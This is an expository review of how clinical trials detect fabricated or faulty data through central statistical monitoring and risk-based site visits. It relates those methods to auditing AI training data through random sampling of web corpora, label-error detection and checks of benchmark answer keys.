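Venet and colleagues describe a trial in which several centres in one country used equipment from the same miscalibrated batch. No centre had a very small p-value, because so many had the same problem. The statisticians noticed the problem because nearly all the centres with the lowest p-values were in that country, and inspectors then traced it to the equipment.

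In another of their examples, comparing centres would have helped little because the problem affected the whole trial. Patients with a psychiatric disease could join only if they scored below 20 on a rating scale. The trial's designers had expected about half to qualify, but two-thirds did. Statisticians compared scores from an initial screening with those recorded just before entry and found that the later scores clustered just below 20. Doctors had apparently lowered them so that patients would qualify.

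The same weakness would affect a comparison of websites. If a text extraction program garbles tables on every site, no site will look unusual. An auditor would have to compare the corpus with something outside it, such as the original pages or the output of a different program.

### Tests by other groups

Four of the seven people who wrote the reanalysis worked for CluePoints, and three, including Buyse, held its stock. Trotta, Kabeya and colleagues (2019) tested the scoring method more broadly in *Detection of atypical data in multicenter clinical trials using unsupervised statistical monitoring*. They altered data from a Japanese stomach cancer trial and asked a blinded team to find the altered centres. The false-positive rate stayed below 7% in every scenario, and the method did well when one or a few centres were affected. That study also had authors from CluePoints.

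Niangoran and colleagues at the University of Bordeaux, who had no ties to the company, found a similar false-positive rate but much weaker detection. They simulated trials with ten centres of 50 patients each and shifted the average of one variable at one centre. They then compared the mixed-effects model with a simple t-test, which does not account for natural differences between centres.

| Shift in the centre's average | Sensitivity, mixed-effects model | Sensitivity, t-test |
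|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 69% |
| 20% | 26% | 90% |
| 30% | 54% | 98% |
| 40% | 81% | 100% |

The t-test had a far higher detection rate than the mixed-effects model, but it wrongly flagged at least 55% of the sound centres, compared with fewer than 10% for the mixed-effects model. In the main simulation, a shift of 10% was no larger than the normal standard deviation between centres, so any method that tolerates ordinary differences will usually miss it. Niangoran and colleagues conclude that statistical monitoring should supplement other checks, not replace them.

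These sensitivities apply to a single variable, while the full score pools hundreds. A fabricator usually distorts many variables, so the score should detect fabrication more often than the table suggests. The table is a better guide to narrow problems, such as one faulty instrument.

Van den Bor, Vaessen and colleagues (2017) also found centre 2013, without the company's software. In *A computationally simple central monitoring procedure, effectively applied to empirical trial data*, they used only the data that centres collect before treatment starts. They ran seven analyses, each of which flags about 10% of centres, and treated any centre with three or more flags as suspect. If the seven were independent, an honest centre would reach three flags about 2.6% of the time, or one or two centres in a trial of 60. They repeated the procedure as the data accumulated, and most runs caught the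 fraudulent centre. They caution that the procedure still needs testing on other trials with known fabrication.

Trials with known fraud are scarce. Fronc and colleagues tabulate 13 studies of established methods, only three of which used unmodified data from such a trial. Two are the studies of ESPS2. The third, *Central statistical monitoring* (Pogue, Devereaux and colleagues, 2013), used data from a trial in which 9 of 109 centres had fabricated data. The study built its risk scores from those data, so the scores' success on the same trial would be weak evidence of how they perform elsewhere.

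### Planted fabrication

Because there are few known frauds to study, researchers can plant false data themselves, as others have since done with poison in training data. In an experiment published in 2016, the drug-company consortium TransCelerate used data from a finished trial of chronic lung disease with 178 centres and 1,554 patients. Specialists in the disease made up data for 43 patients at seven centres. A team of clinicians, statisticians, monitors and data managers then developed rules for flagging centres, based on low variation, repeated values, favourite digits, visit dates, adverse events and correlations. The team tested the rules on four versions of the data, representing trials of different sizes.

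| Version of the trial | Centres flagged | Fabricating centres found, out of 7 | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 (25%) | 6 | 13% |
| 1A | 28 (16%) | 5 | 18% |
| 2 | 19 (31%) | 5 | 26% |
| 2A | 11 (19%) | 3 | 27% |

The version that detected fraud best also produced the most false alarms, 39. Whether that is acceptable depends on the cost of following them up. Visiting 45 centres to find six frauds is expensive, but cheaper than visiting all 178, and the cost falls further if a statistician can dismiss most of the flags without a visit.

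The fabrication here was much smaller than in ESPS2, affecting the data of about six patients per centre, against more than 400 at centre 2013. Any statistical test has little power with so few patients. *Central site monitoring* (Lindblad, Manukyan and colleagues, 2014) describes an older experiment with a similar outcome. A statistician planted data invented by three doctors at 3 of 18 centres, and the analysis found one of the three but also flagged one honest centre.

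Planted data also have a weakness, because a specialist who fakes records for an experiment may do it differently from a doctor with money or a reputation at stake. The specialist may be more careful, because the whole task is to fool the statisticians, or less careful, because being caught has no consequences.

### Central review against official inspections

Lindblad and colleagues avoided that problem by using real trials that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already inspected. The agency picked four new-drug applications, two with data its inspectors had found unreliable and two with data they had found acceptable. Statisticians at the EMMES Corporation, a research company, received the data knowing that two of the four applications had failed inspection, but not which two.

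The statisticians looked at eight things: the pace of enrolment, the balance between treatment groups, the timing of visits, variation in measurements, values repeated from visit to visit, missing data, preferences for particular final digits, and adverse events. Most centres had fewer than ten patients, too few for formal tests to be reliable, so the statisticians mainly inspected graphs. They then rated their level of concern about each of the 413 centres as high, moderate, mild or none.

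The statisticians identified both failed applications. Someone who knew that two had failed would have had a one-in-six chance of guessing both, so the results for individual centres are more informative. The FDA had inspected 21 centres and found serious problems at six. The statisticians had rated five of those six a high concern. The sixth had kept poor records of its drug supplies, and the data the statisticians received did not include those records.

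The false-positive rate depends on which rating triggers an inspection. None of the six centres that passed inspection without problems had a high rating, but five had at least a mild one. Nearly half of all 413 centres also had at least a mild rating, often for harmless habits such as rounding blood pressure to the nearest 5. A sponsor that inspected every centre rated above "no concern" would avoid only about half of its visits.

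One of the bad centres put nine patients in a row on treatment B, although the trial was meant to assign two patients to treatment A for every one on B. The probability of this happening by chance for any given nine patients is about 1 in 20,000. FDA inspectors found that the centre had not followed the procedures for keeping the treatment assignments secret.

The sponsors of all these trials had already sent monitors to the centres, so the statisticians found serious problems that people reading individual records had missed or failed to resolve. The comparison is incomplete, though, because the FDA chose which centres to inspect based on features of the applications and the centres, and it never visited most of the centres that the statisticians rated. Nobody knows how many of the unvisited centres with low ratings had serious problems. In the later TEMPER study, monitors also visited unflagged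 centres to address this gap. The statisticians also used final data, although Lindblad and colleagues found that some of the same patterns were visible with only a third of the patients.

### What individual records add

All these methods need data on individual patients. Journals usually receive only summaries, such as the average age in each treatment group. John Carlisle, an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, became worried about fabricated trials and began to ask authors for spreadsheets with a row for each patient. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) reports on 526 trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020.

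Carlisle found false data in 67 of the 153 trials with spreadsheets (44%) and in 6 of the 373 without (2%). That comparison exaggerates the value of the spreadsheets, because the journal at first requested them only for trials that already looked suspicious. In early 2019, it began to request them routinely from the countries that submitted the most trials. The share of all submitted trials in which Carlisle found false data then rose from 4% to 29%. Selecting suspicious trials cannot explain that rise, because the figures include trials without spreadsheets. The date of submission made no clear difference once Carlisle accounted for whether a spreadsheet was available, so there is little sign that trials became worse over the same period.

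Summaries contained some clues. Random assignment should make the treatment groups similar at the start of a trial, apart from chance differences, and Carlisle calculated how unlikely each trial's starting averages were. But 61 of the 73 trials with false data had a p-value above 0.01, so an editor who requested spreadsheets only for trials below that threshold would have missed 84% of them. Similarly, a website's average quality score may look normal even if many of its pages are copied or invented, and an auditor may need to read the pages to detect this.

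The spreadsheets contained repeated runs of numbers, blocks of copied rows and impossible values, but these faults were easy to overlook. Carlisle edited one trial through five revisions and published it before the journal had asked for the data. The trial's spreadsheet had 536 rows and 91 columns, and Carlisle saw the copied blocks only after sorting the patients by age, height and weight.

The label "false" is the opinion of one editor, Carlisle, who knew who had written each trial and where. Carlisle was more likely to distrust authors with a bad record, and acknowledges that personal bias may have influenced the differences between countries. The ESPS2 team checked hospital notes and blood samples, but nobody did this for Carlisle's judgements. The category also includes honest mistakes. The journal published two of the trials after their authors had corrected what seemed to be minor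 errors.

Some copying is visible only when trials are compared. While writing the paper, Carlisle opened three spreadsheets from the same authors side by side and noticed that they shared some patients, with altered ages, heights or weights.

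## Choosing which centres to inspect

Most trial centres make mistakes, such as losing forms, misreading the trial's rules or forgetting to get a signature, rather than inventing patients. A sponsor that has given up full verification because of its low yield still has to decide how much to check at each centre and which centres to visit first. Two European studies tested the usual ways of making these decisions in ongoing trials. ADAMON compared light with heavy monitoring, and TEMPER tested whether warning indicators identify the centres with serious problems.

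### Lighter and heavier monitoring

In the ADAMON study (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017, *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*), researchers randomly assigned 213 centres in 11 academic trials to one of two kinds of monitoring. They assigned whole centres rather than patients because a monitor who finds a fault retrains the staff, which affects every later patient at that centre.

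At 104 centres, monitors checked all the data for every patient against the hospital notes. At the other 109, the amount of checking depended on the risk. In low-risk trials, monitors normally visited each centre once, confirmed that every patient recruited so far existed and had consented, and checked other key data for at least 20% of them. In medium-risk trials, they made an early visit to judge whether the centre had noticeable problems. They then visited centres with problems at least three times a year and checked data for half of the patients, and visited the rest at least once a year and checked data for 20%. ADAMON left out high-risk trials, for which risk-based monitoring would have been almost as extensive as full monitoring.

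Independent auditors, who did not know how closely each centre had been monitored, then reviewed the records of 1,618 patients at 156 centres. They looked for major faults in consent, eligibility, treatment, measurement of the trial's main outcome and reporting of serious adverse events. They did not count faults that a monitor had found and the centre had corrected.

ADAMON was a *non-inferiority* study, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The team set the margin at 0.60 on the logit scale (the natural logarithm of the odds), which multiplies the odds of a fault by about 1.8. At the fault rates the team expected, that meant a rise from 7% of patients to 12%. The estimated difference was −0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.40 to 0.33. The whole interval lies below 0.60, so the lighter monitoring passed. The heavier monitoring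 took 2.1 times as many visits and 2.7 times as many hours on site.

The auditors found far more faults than the team had planned for. Overall, 62% of patients had at least one, ranging from 18% in one trial to 99% in another. The margin is generous at such rates. If half of the patients have a fault under heavy monitoring, a margin of 0.60 would let the share rise to 65% under light monitoring. The result is tighter, with an upper limit of 0.33, which corresponds to a rise from 50% to about 58%.

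The high rates also make the two groups harder to tell apart. Of the 292 faults in consent, 180 concerned the date beside the patient's signature, and Brosteanu and colleagues blame needlessly complicated trial rules for many of the other faults. Checking forms against notes would not prevent faults that come from the trial's design, and a large number of these in both groups can hide a difference in the few faults that matter. This may have happened with serious adverse events. In the raw counts, of the events that centres reported late or not at all, they never reported 31% under light monitoring and 18% under heavy monitoring.

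ADAMON also gives a rare estimate of how much monitors miss. Monitors and auditors both checked the consent of 1,402 patients. The monitors reported faults for 432 of them, and the auditors later found faults for 76 of the remaining 970. If the monitors' findings were all correct, they found at most 85% of the cases of faulty consent, because the auditors may have missed some too.

Brosteanu and colleagues warn that they "have not shown that on-site monitoring can be safely omitted". Even the lighter plan averaged 2.7 visits per centre. They also did not examine whether the faults affected the results of the 11 trials.

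Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, a 2021 review of eight studies, includes one that dropped visits at some centres. All centres had central statistical monitoring and checks by their own staff, and some also had an annual visit. Major or critical findings turned up for 6.4% of participants at the visited centres and 3.8% at the others, so the centres without visits probably had some undetected faults. According to Cochrane, none of the missed faults seriously affected patients' safety or the trial's results. The visits cost about $2 million, though Cochrane has very low confidence in that figure.

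### Flagged and unflagged centres

A sponsor that makes fewer visits needs to send its monitors to the centres most likely to have problems. In *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018) tested a common way of choosing them, which is to visit centres that trigger warning indicators. Their study, TEMPER, took place within three large cancer trials run by a unit at University College London, each of which already used between 10 and 17 indicators. One indicator flagged a centre that had returned fewer than 80% of its expected forms. Others flagged missing values, questions left unanswered for more than three months, unusual rates of serious adverse events, and breaches of the trial's rules. Staff could also record a "general concern", for example after a worrying exchange with a centre.

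Every few months the trial teams reviewed the scores and chose centres to visit. Software then matched each chosen centre with a low-scoring one that had a similar number of patients and had been in the trial for a similar time. The mean score was 4.0 for the chosen centres and 0.8 for their matches. Monitors visited both, usually within four weeks of each other, and planned the same checks at each.

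The study counted the centres with at least one new "major" or "critical" finding, meaning one the trial team did not already know about. A critical finding could seriously affect patients' rights or safety, or cast doubt on key data. A major finding was a breach with less serious consequences. Enough lesser findings together could also receive the higher grade.

Monitors found such a problem at 37 of the 42 flagged centres and 34 of the 42 unflagged ones. The difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.365).

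| Findings counted | Flagged centres with at least one | Unflagged centres with at least one | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All major and critical | 88.1% | 81.0% | 7.1 (−8.3 to 22.5) |
| Without re-consent | 85.7% | 59.5% | 26.2 (8.0 to 44.4) |
| Without any consent findings | 69.0% | 45.2% | 23.8 (3.3 to 44.4) |
| Critical only | 36% | 19% | 17 (−2 to 35) |

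Stenning and colleagues concluded that the indicators were "not sufficiently discriminatory". They had expected findings at about 70% of flagged centres and designed the study to detect a drop to 40% or less at the others. But monitors found serious problems at four in five centres with good scores, so a good score did not justify skipping a visit.

*Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* (Cragg, Hurley and colleagues, 2021) reports a sensitivity of 52% and a false-positive rate of 38%, calculated from these counts. Tossing a coin for each centre would have given about 50% for both.

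Even the 52% overstates how well flagging would work in practice, because the study visited one unflagged centre for every flagged one. Cragg, Hurley and colleagues (2020) report in *Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings* that these trials normally visited fewer than 10% of their centres in a year. Suppose a trial has 100 centres, flags and visits ten, and has the same rates of findings as TEMPER. Monitors would find problems at about nine of the ten, but about 73 of the other 90 would also have problems. The visits would reach 11% of the centres with problems, compared with 10% if the sponsor picked centres at random.

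No single indicator did much better. The only three with even a modest association with findings were slow answers to queries, breaches of the trial's rules, and the staff's general concern. Stenning and colleagues tested many combinations without adjusting for the number of tests, so some of these associations may be due to chance. High recruitment and poor return of forms, both common reasons for a visit, did not clearly predict findings. However, the sample could reveal only large differences, and a few indicators, such as unusual rates of serious adverse events, were triggered too rarely to judge.

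A sponsor who had visited only the flagged centres would have found serious problems at 88% of them and might have concluded that the indicators worked. An auditor of training data who reads only websites with high risk scores could make the same mistake. To test whether the score is useful, the auditor also has to read pages from a comparable set of low-scoring sites, ideally without knowing which sites scored high.

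### The effect of leaving out re-consent

The gap between flagged and unflagged centres grew from 7 percentage points to 26 (p = 0.007) when findings about missing or late re-consent were excluded. Centres in these trials had to ask enrolled patients to sign an updated consent form when new safety information emerged. Failures to do this, or to do it in time, made up 162 of the 312 individual findings.

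There were good reasons to analyse the data this way. An independent committee recommended the analysis before anyone had compared the groups, and its members graded the findings without knowing which centres the indicators had flagged. They argued that most of the updates to the consent forms were minor changes to the list of side effects, which a letter could have explained without a new signature. Few of the indicators related to consent forms, so they were unlikely to predict this problem.

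The analysis is still secondary and covers only 84 visits, and the true difference could be as small as 8 points. The monitors also knew which centres the indicators had flagged, although the committee's blind review limits how much this could have influenced the grades. The analysis is fair evidence that the indicators are of some use in detecting problems other than re-consent. It does not justify ignoring the unflagged centres, because 59.5% of them still had a major or critical finding. In the example with 100 centres, visiting the ten flagged ones would now reach about 14% of the centres with problems.

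Cochrane combined two studies and estimated that visits guided by central monitoring were 1.83 times as likely as regular visits to turn up serious findings. But the confidence interval runs from 0.51 to 6.55, so guided visits could be anywhere from about half to more than six times as likely to do so.

### Gross fraud and ordinary quality

These results are consistent with the detection of centre 2013, because finding a fabricator and ranking ordinary centres are different tasks. The fabricator had left odd patterns in many variables across hundreds of patients' data, and nearly every other centre was honest. In TEMPER, most centres had some serious fault, typically a late signature or an unreported hospital stay. A ranking can separate such centres only if some are clearly worse than others and the indicators measure what makes them worse.

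The answer also depends on how serious a problem must be to count. The 2021 review by Cragg and colleagues summarises a small comparison by Knott and colleagues, who used central statistical monitoring. Monitors found some kind of problem at 11 of the 12 flagged centres and 2 of the 9 unflagged ones, a much better separation than in TEMPER. But only one of the 21 centres, a flagged one, had a problem that they rated as serious. If only serious problems count, the method missed none, and 11 of its 12 flags were false alarms.

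Cragg and colleagues found 20 reports on central statistical monitoring, seven of which focused on fraud or misconduct. They suggest that this may be too much emphasis, because extensive fabrication is so rare that individual cases become notorious, and a method tuned to detect it may miss badly calibrated equipment or poorly trained staff.

As in the stroke trial, unusual data do not always mean poor quality. de Viron and colleagues describe a centre in a digestive disease trial whose inconsistency score rose from 1.6 to 3.31 while the study team was addressing its problems. Fifteen of its 19 warnings reflected unusually sick patients and national rules that made some assessments inapplicable. The team investigated the other four, which concerned missing data and unreported adverse events, and three improved.

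Across 159 trials that used the software, the score fell after an investigation in 83% of cases, compared with 56% in two older trials without central monitoring. De Viron and colleagues take this as evidence that the software improves quality. They acknowledge that extreme scores tend to become less extreme without any intervention, which may explain most of the 56%. The comparison is also weakened by a difference in timing. The analysis took the final score at the end of the older trials, but in the trials that used the software it took the score when the study team closed the case, usually because they judged the problem solved. The analysis also covers only problems the software flagged, so it cannot show how many it missed.

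### Faults that leave no mark in the data

Statistical tests on the trial database cannot detect missing consent, because signing the form does not affect a patient's blood pressure readings. Monitors find missing signatures by checking the paper forms.

Sponsors can check some of a centre's paperwork without a visit by asking the centre to send it in. In their 2020 follow-up, Cragg and colleagues examined whether a trial's central staff could have detected or prevented each of TEMPER's 312 major and critical findings. They proposed 56 procedures, such as checking a copy of every consent form before a patient starts treatment and keeping a log of who has signed an updated form. After consulting trial staff about feasibility, they concluded that central procedures could in theory have done so for 306 of the findings (98%).

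The remaining six required someone to read the hospital notes. In two cases, the centre had wrongly answered no to a form's direct question about whether a particular adverse event had occurred. In two others, the centre had misreported which medicines a patient was taking when they joined the trial. One centre had graded a life-threatening event as moderate, and one had failed to report that a patient's hospital stay had grown longer.

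Cragg and colleagues call the 98% a best case. Only 87 of the 450 people they consulted replied, most of them connected with the same university's trials, and no one has tried all the procedures together. Some of the three trials already used a few of these procedures and still had the faults. Collecting and checking thousands of forms also takes time at the centres and in the trial office.

In training data, the nearest equivalent to consent is permission to use a work. An unlawfully copied novel contains the same words as a licensed copy, so a quality filter or a statistical comparison of sources won't reveal the difference. An auditor needs the licence or a record of where the file came from. As with consent forms, that record is easier to collect when the data arrive than to reconstruct later.

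### What regulators now ask for

Regulators have moved in the same direction as these studies but have not prescribed a method. The international guideline comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree on common standards. The 1996 version stated that "in general there is a need for on-site monitoring". Under the current version, ICH E6(R3), central monitoring can add to site visits, reduce them or "be used on its own".

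The text published by the European Medicines Agency defines quality as "fitness for purpose", so a trial does not need perfect data. Before the trial starts, the sponsor should identify the *critical to quality factors*, the features on which the protection of participants and the reliability of the results depend. Monitoring should concentrate on these factors, in proportion to the risk to participants and the importance of the data. Where relevant, the sponsor also sets acceptable ranges in advance, such as a limit on how many patients may miss the main measurement. If the trial goes outside a range, the sponsor has to find out whether there is a systematic problem.

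Under the guideline, sponsors should also avoid unnecessary complexity in their trials. This may help more than extra checking if Brosteanu and colleagues are right that complicated rules contributed to ADAMON's high fault rates. The guideline still requires some checks that monitors cannot do from the trial database alone, such as confirming that each patient consented before taking part. A sponsor that relies on central monitoring therefore needs some way to see evidence of consent.

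In the European Union, the guideline's principles and its first annex, which sets out the main duties of sponsors and investigators, took effect on 23 July 2025. A second annex, on remote data collection and the use of data from routine care, takes effect on 15 January 2027. The US Food and Drug Administration released its final guidance on E6(R3) in September 2025 (Galio, 2026, *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked*).

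The guideline does not specify which indicators or statistical tests sponsors should use to choose centres for a visit. The 2021 review found 30 reports of methods for choosing them. Only one, TEMPER, was designed in advance, with a control group, to test whether monitors using a method are sent to the worst centres. The reviewers, two of whom had worked on TEMPER, judged that no method was yet reliable enough for wider use.

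## Finding common faults: samples of web corpora and checks on annotators

An auditor can find common faults in training data by reading a random sample, without any warning indicators. If a third of a corpus is garbled, anyone who reads a hundred lines of such a sample will notice. Yet for years developers trained translation software and language models on large multilingual corpora that almost nobody had checked this way.

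### A hundred lines from each corpus

Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, recruited 51 volunteers to read samples from 205 corpora, each covering one language or language pair. The corpora came from five public datasets: CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix, which pair sentences with their translations, and OSCAR and mC4, which contain text in single languages.

For each corpus, a volunteer read 100 random lines, or all of them if there were fewer. Correct lines could be ordinary text, very short phrases or boilerplate. Faulty lines could be wrong translations, text in the wrong language, or not language at all, such as strings of broken characters. Volunteers also marked offensive and pornographic lines. They gave rough translations the benefit of the doubt, so the results are closer to an upper limit on quality than to an average.

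Fifteen of the 205 corpora had no correct lines in the sample, and 87 were less than half correct. Much of the text labelled Hawaiian in mC4 was Twi, a language of Ghana.

| Dataset | Corpora sampled | Correct lines, each corpus counted equally | Correct lines, weighted by corpus size | Corpora less than half correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 |
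| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 |

The two percentage columns help explain why so few people had noticed. A line drawn at random from mC4 has a 63% chance of being in one of its eight largest languages, whose corpora were all nearly perfect. The bad corpora were mostly small, so an auditor had to sample each language separately to find them. Similarly, a random sample of patients from a whole trial would include few from its smallest centres.

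Kreutzer and colleagues deliberately included the smallest corpora, so the 87 bad ones do not show how common such corpora are. Only one person read each line, and some readers did not speak the language, so they relied on dictionaries and web searches. In a test on CCAligned, non-speakers agreed with speakers 79% of the time about whether a line was correct. This agreement is too low to distinguish a corpus that is 70% correct from one that is 80% correct, but high enough to identify one that is almost all noise. Reading took between two minutes and two hours per corpus.

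Repairing the corpora was harder than finding the faults. The team removed lines that a language-identification program classified as being in the wrong language. In the noisy corpora, the median share of correct lines rose from 14% to 44%, but the filter also removed most of the good text. The Lingala corpus went from 8% correct to 80% and lost half of its correct sentences.

Some evidence suggests that these faults mattered. For 21 languages, Kreutzer and colleagues compared the quality of each corpus with the performance of a translation model trained on similar data. The rank correlation with performance (which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly) was 0.44 for the share of correct lines, 0.66 for the amount of data, and 0.73 for their product, which estimates the number of good sentences. These correlations cannot establish the cause, but the model seems to have done best where it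 had the most usable text.

### What a sample can establish

Suppose an auditor reads 100 random documents and finds 30 faulty. The best estimate of the fault rate is 30%, and an approximate 95% confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*),

where *p* is the share of faulty documents in the sample and *n* is the sample size. Here the square root is about 0.046, so the interval is 30% plus or minus 9 points, or 21% to 39%. An auditor who needs to know only whether the corpus has a serious problem can stop there. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many documents.

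The formula does not include the size of the corpus, so a random sample of 100 documents gives as precise an estimate for a billion documents as for a million. This is why Kreutzer and colleagues could learn so much from less than 0.003% of each dataset's sentences.

The formula fails if the auditor finds no faults, because it then gives an interval of zero width. The auditor can instead work out how high the fault rate could be before a clean sample became very unlikely. If the rate is *p*, the probability that all *n* documents are sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If 100 documents contain no faults, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3%. For 3,000 documents, the limit is about 0.1%.

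A limit of 0.1% would still allow nearly 3.9 million faulty documents in the final mix of Dolma 3. That many garbled pages would probably do little harm, but 250 poisoned documents would be far too rare for the sample to detect.

The rule also assumes that the reader recognises every fault. A reader who catches only 80% of them has in effect read 2,400 documents instead of 3,000, and the limit rises to 0.125%.

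It also assumes that the documents are independent. This matters in *VeRA* (2026), which describes a way to generate new versions of mathematics problems. Experts checked 209 generated problems and found no errors, which puts the error rate below 1.4%. But versions of the same original problem share the program that computes their answers, so one bug could spoil all of them. Counting each of the 149 families of problems once raises the upper limit to 2.0%. Web pages may not be independent either, since thousands of pages on one site may come from a single template.

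### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Later datasets have come with checks of this kind. For *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages, fluent speakers read an average of 348 random documents per language in 23 languages. Few documents were in the wrong language, except in the Bosnian sample, where 66% to 75% were (95% confidence interval) because most of the text was Serbian, and the Asturian sample, where 19% to 31% were. Leftover menus, cut-off sentences and similar remnants were much more common, affecting 29% to 43% of English documents and 47% to 61% of Japanese ones, but at most 3% of German ones.

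These intervals account for chance in which documents were sampled, but not for differences between readers. One of two Czech readers called 34% of the text "unnatural" and the other called 1% unnatural, yet the published interval for Czech is 24% to 30%. Reading more documents would narrow the interval but would not settle what counts as unnatural. An auditor should have two people read some of the same documents before trusting such a figure.

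*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), which describes the previous release, used samples to compare sources. For each language, the team read 50 documents from each of four groups of crawls, divided by age and by the organisation that made them. Unnatural text was about half as common in the newer Common Crawl data as in the other three groups. The team planned to use such results to choose crawls for the next release.

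The HPLT 3.0 team chose which languages to check based on the readers available, and Lombard, spoken in northern Italy and southern Switzerland, was not among them. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, applied the method of Kreutzer and colleagues to Lombard. Only 12 of 100 documents from the Lombard part of HPLT 3.0 were correct. Most of the rest were in other languages, including Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese. In NLLB, a dataset of translated sentences that supposedly contains 8.7 million Lombard-English pairs, 99 of the 100 sampled pairs were unusable. Five years after Kreutzer and colleagues' audit, corpora for small languages can still be mostly noise.

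Larger languages have problems of their own. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) audited the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2, a widely used multilingual corpus. They gave an AI agent tools for querying the documents and let it read up to 300 of them per run. In all three runs, the agent found a "content farm", a network of 2,851 web hosts filled with machine-generated pages. It accounted for 1.4 million of the Slovak documents (5.3%) and 12% of the words. In one crawl from 2023, its share reached 39%.

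The farm had passed the corpus's filters easily. Šuppa and colleagues tried stricter settings for language confidence and duplication, and 87% of the farm's pages still passed, compared with 52% of all other pages. An auditor who used these measures as warning indicators would have ranked the farm among the safest parts of the corpus. A random sample would have exposed it. A sample of 300 would contain 16 farm pages on average, and the chance of drawing none is less than one in ten million. The same model identified the farm when it read 300 random documents without any tools.

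Reading a random sample of documents is less effective for finding smaller problems. One network of pornographic pages made up 0.2% of the corpus. A sample of 300 documents has about a 45% chance of including at least one of its pages, and a reader could not tell from a single page that it belonged to a network.

The study also compared random samples with samples that concentrated on suspicious documents. After reading 300 documents, the model proposed rules for picking out faulty pages, and a Slovak speaker judged some of the pages without knowing which rule had selected them. A rule passed if at least half of its pages were faulty. Random documents led to two successful rules, while documents with low language-confidence scores, which make up only 0.5% of the corpus, led to four. That was more than any run of the agent produced. This is weak evidence for choosing documents by risk, because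 Šuppa and colleagues ran each strategy only once and some rules concerned text in the wrong language, which a language score should help to find.

The human check cast doubt on one of the agent's seven findings, a supposed network of machine-translated pages. The speaker found only 1 of 14 pages faulty, about the same rate as in random documents. Once a rule has passed, software can apply it to the whole corpus. The full set of rules ran over all 26.5 million documents in less than a second because it used measurements that the corpus's publishers had already stored. An auditor can therefore use a small sample to learn which faults to look for, then run a full search to count them.

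### Comparing labels with a model's predictions

Some training data consist of labelled examples, such as a photograph marked "dog" or a comment marked "toxic". A model can help audit these labels by predicting each one and flagging any that differ from its prediction.

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) developed a widely used version of this idea in *Confident Learning*. The auditor splits the data into parts and, for each part, trains a model on the others and uses it to predict the labels in that part. Each example then has a probability for every category, from a model that was not trained on that example. The threshold for each category is the average probability given to that category across the examples labelled with it. If an example's probability for a category other than its label reaches that category's threshold, the method counts the example as a likely error. If several categories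 qualify, it picks the most probable.

Suppose the average is 0.9 for dogs and 0.6 for coyotes, because coyotes are harder for the model to recognise. A picture labelled "dog" to which the model gives a 0.65 probability of being a coyote is a likely error, but a picture labelled "coyote" with a 0.7 probability of being a dog is not, because the model usually gives dogs a much higher probability. A single threshold for both would flag too many labels as errors in the categories where the model tends to be overconfident.

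Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the method to ten well-known datasets of images, text and sound. They showed each flagged example to five paid workers and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. The estimated error rates averaged 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. The estimate for ImageNet, for years the standard test of image recognition, was 5.8%.

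These rates are lower limits because the workers saw only flagged examples. Any faults in the unflagged examples went uncounted, as did any at unflagged centres in the trials where monitors visited only flagged ones.

In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed all 400,000 labels in a collection of scanned documents that researchers use to test document classifiers. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, and the error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters.

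Confident learning would probably miss many of these errors, because it looks for labels that differ from a model's predictions, and models trained on this collection often predict the same wrong labels. The best published model scores 98.8%, but if about a tenth of the test labels are wrong, a model that classified every page correctly would score only about 90%. The leading models must therefore be reproducing most of the errors. Duplicates may contribute to this, since 35% of the test documents have a near-copy in the training set. Statistical comparison of trial centres can likewise miss a fault that many centres share.

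The method has mostly worked well on other data. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested it on 5,000 images with known labels. In one group of tests, the method's estimates of the error rate were between 70% and 101% of the true value, and at least 92% of its flags were right. In another test, where the experimenters had changed about 20% of the labels at random, roughly a quarter of its flags were wrong. An auditor should therefore check a random sample of unflagged labels before treating the number of flags as an error rate.

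### Wrong answers in current benchmarks

A benchmark's answer key is also a set of labels, and the keys for some of the hardest current tests have contained many errors. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts examine each question, its answer and its explanation. The team also had several models solve each question eight times and looked for cases where the models' answers strongly conflicted with the key.

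They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. The 27% accepted unchanged understates the share of correct answers, because some revisions changed only the explanation, and "uncertain" often meant that the reviewers lacked the expertise to decide. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), reviewers read 99 of the physics questions closely and found that 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible answer.

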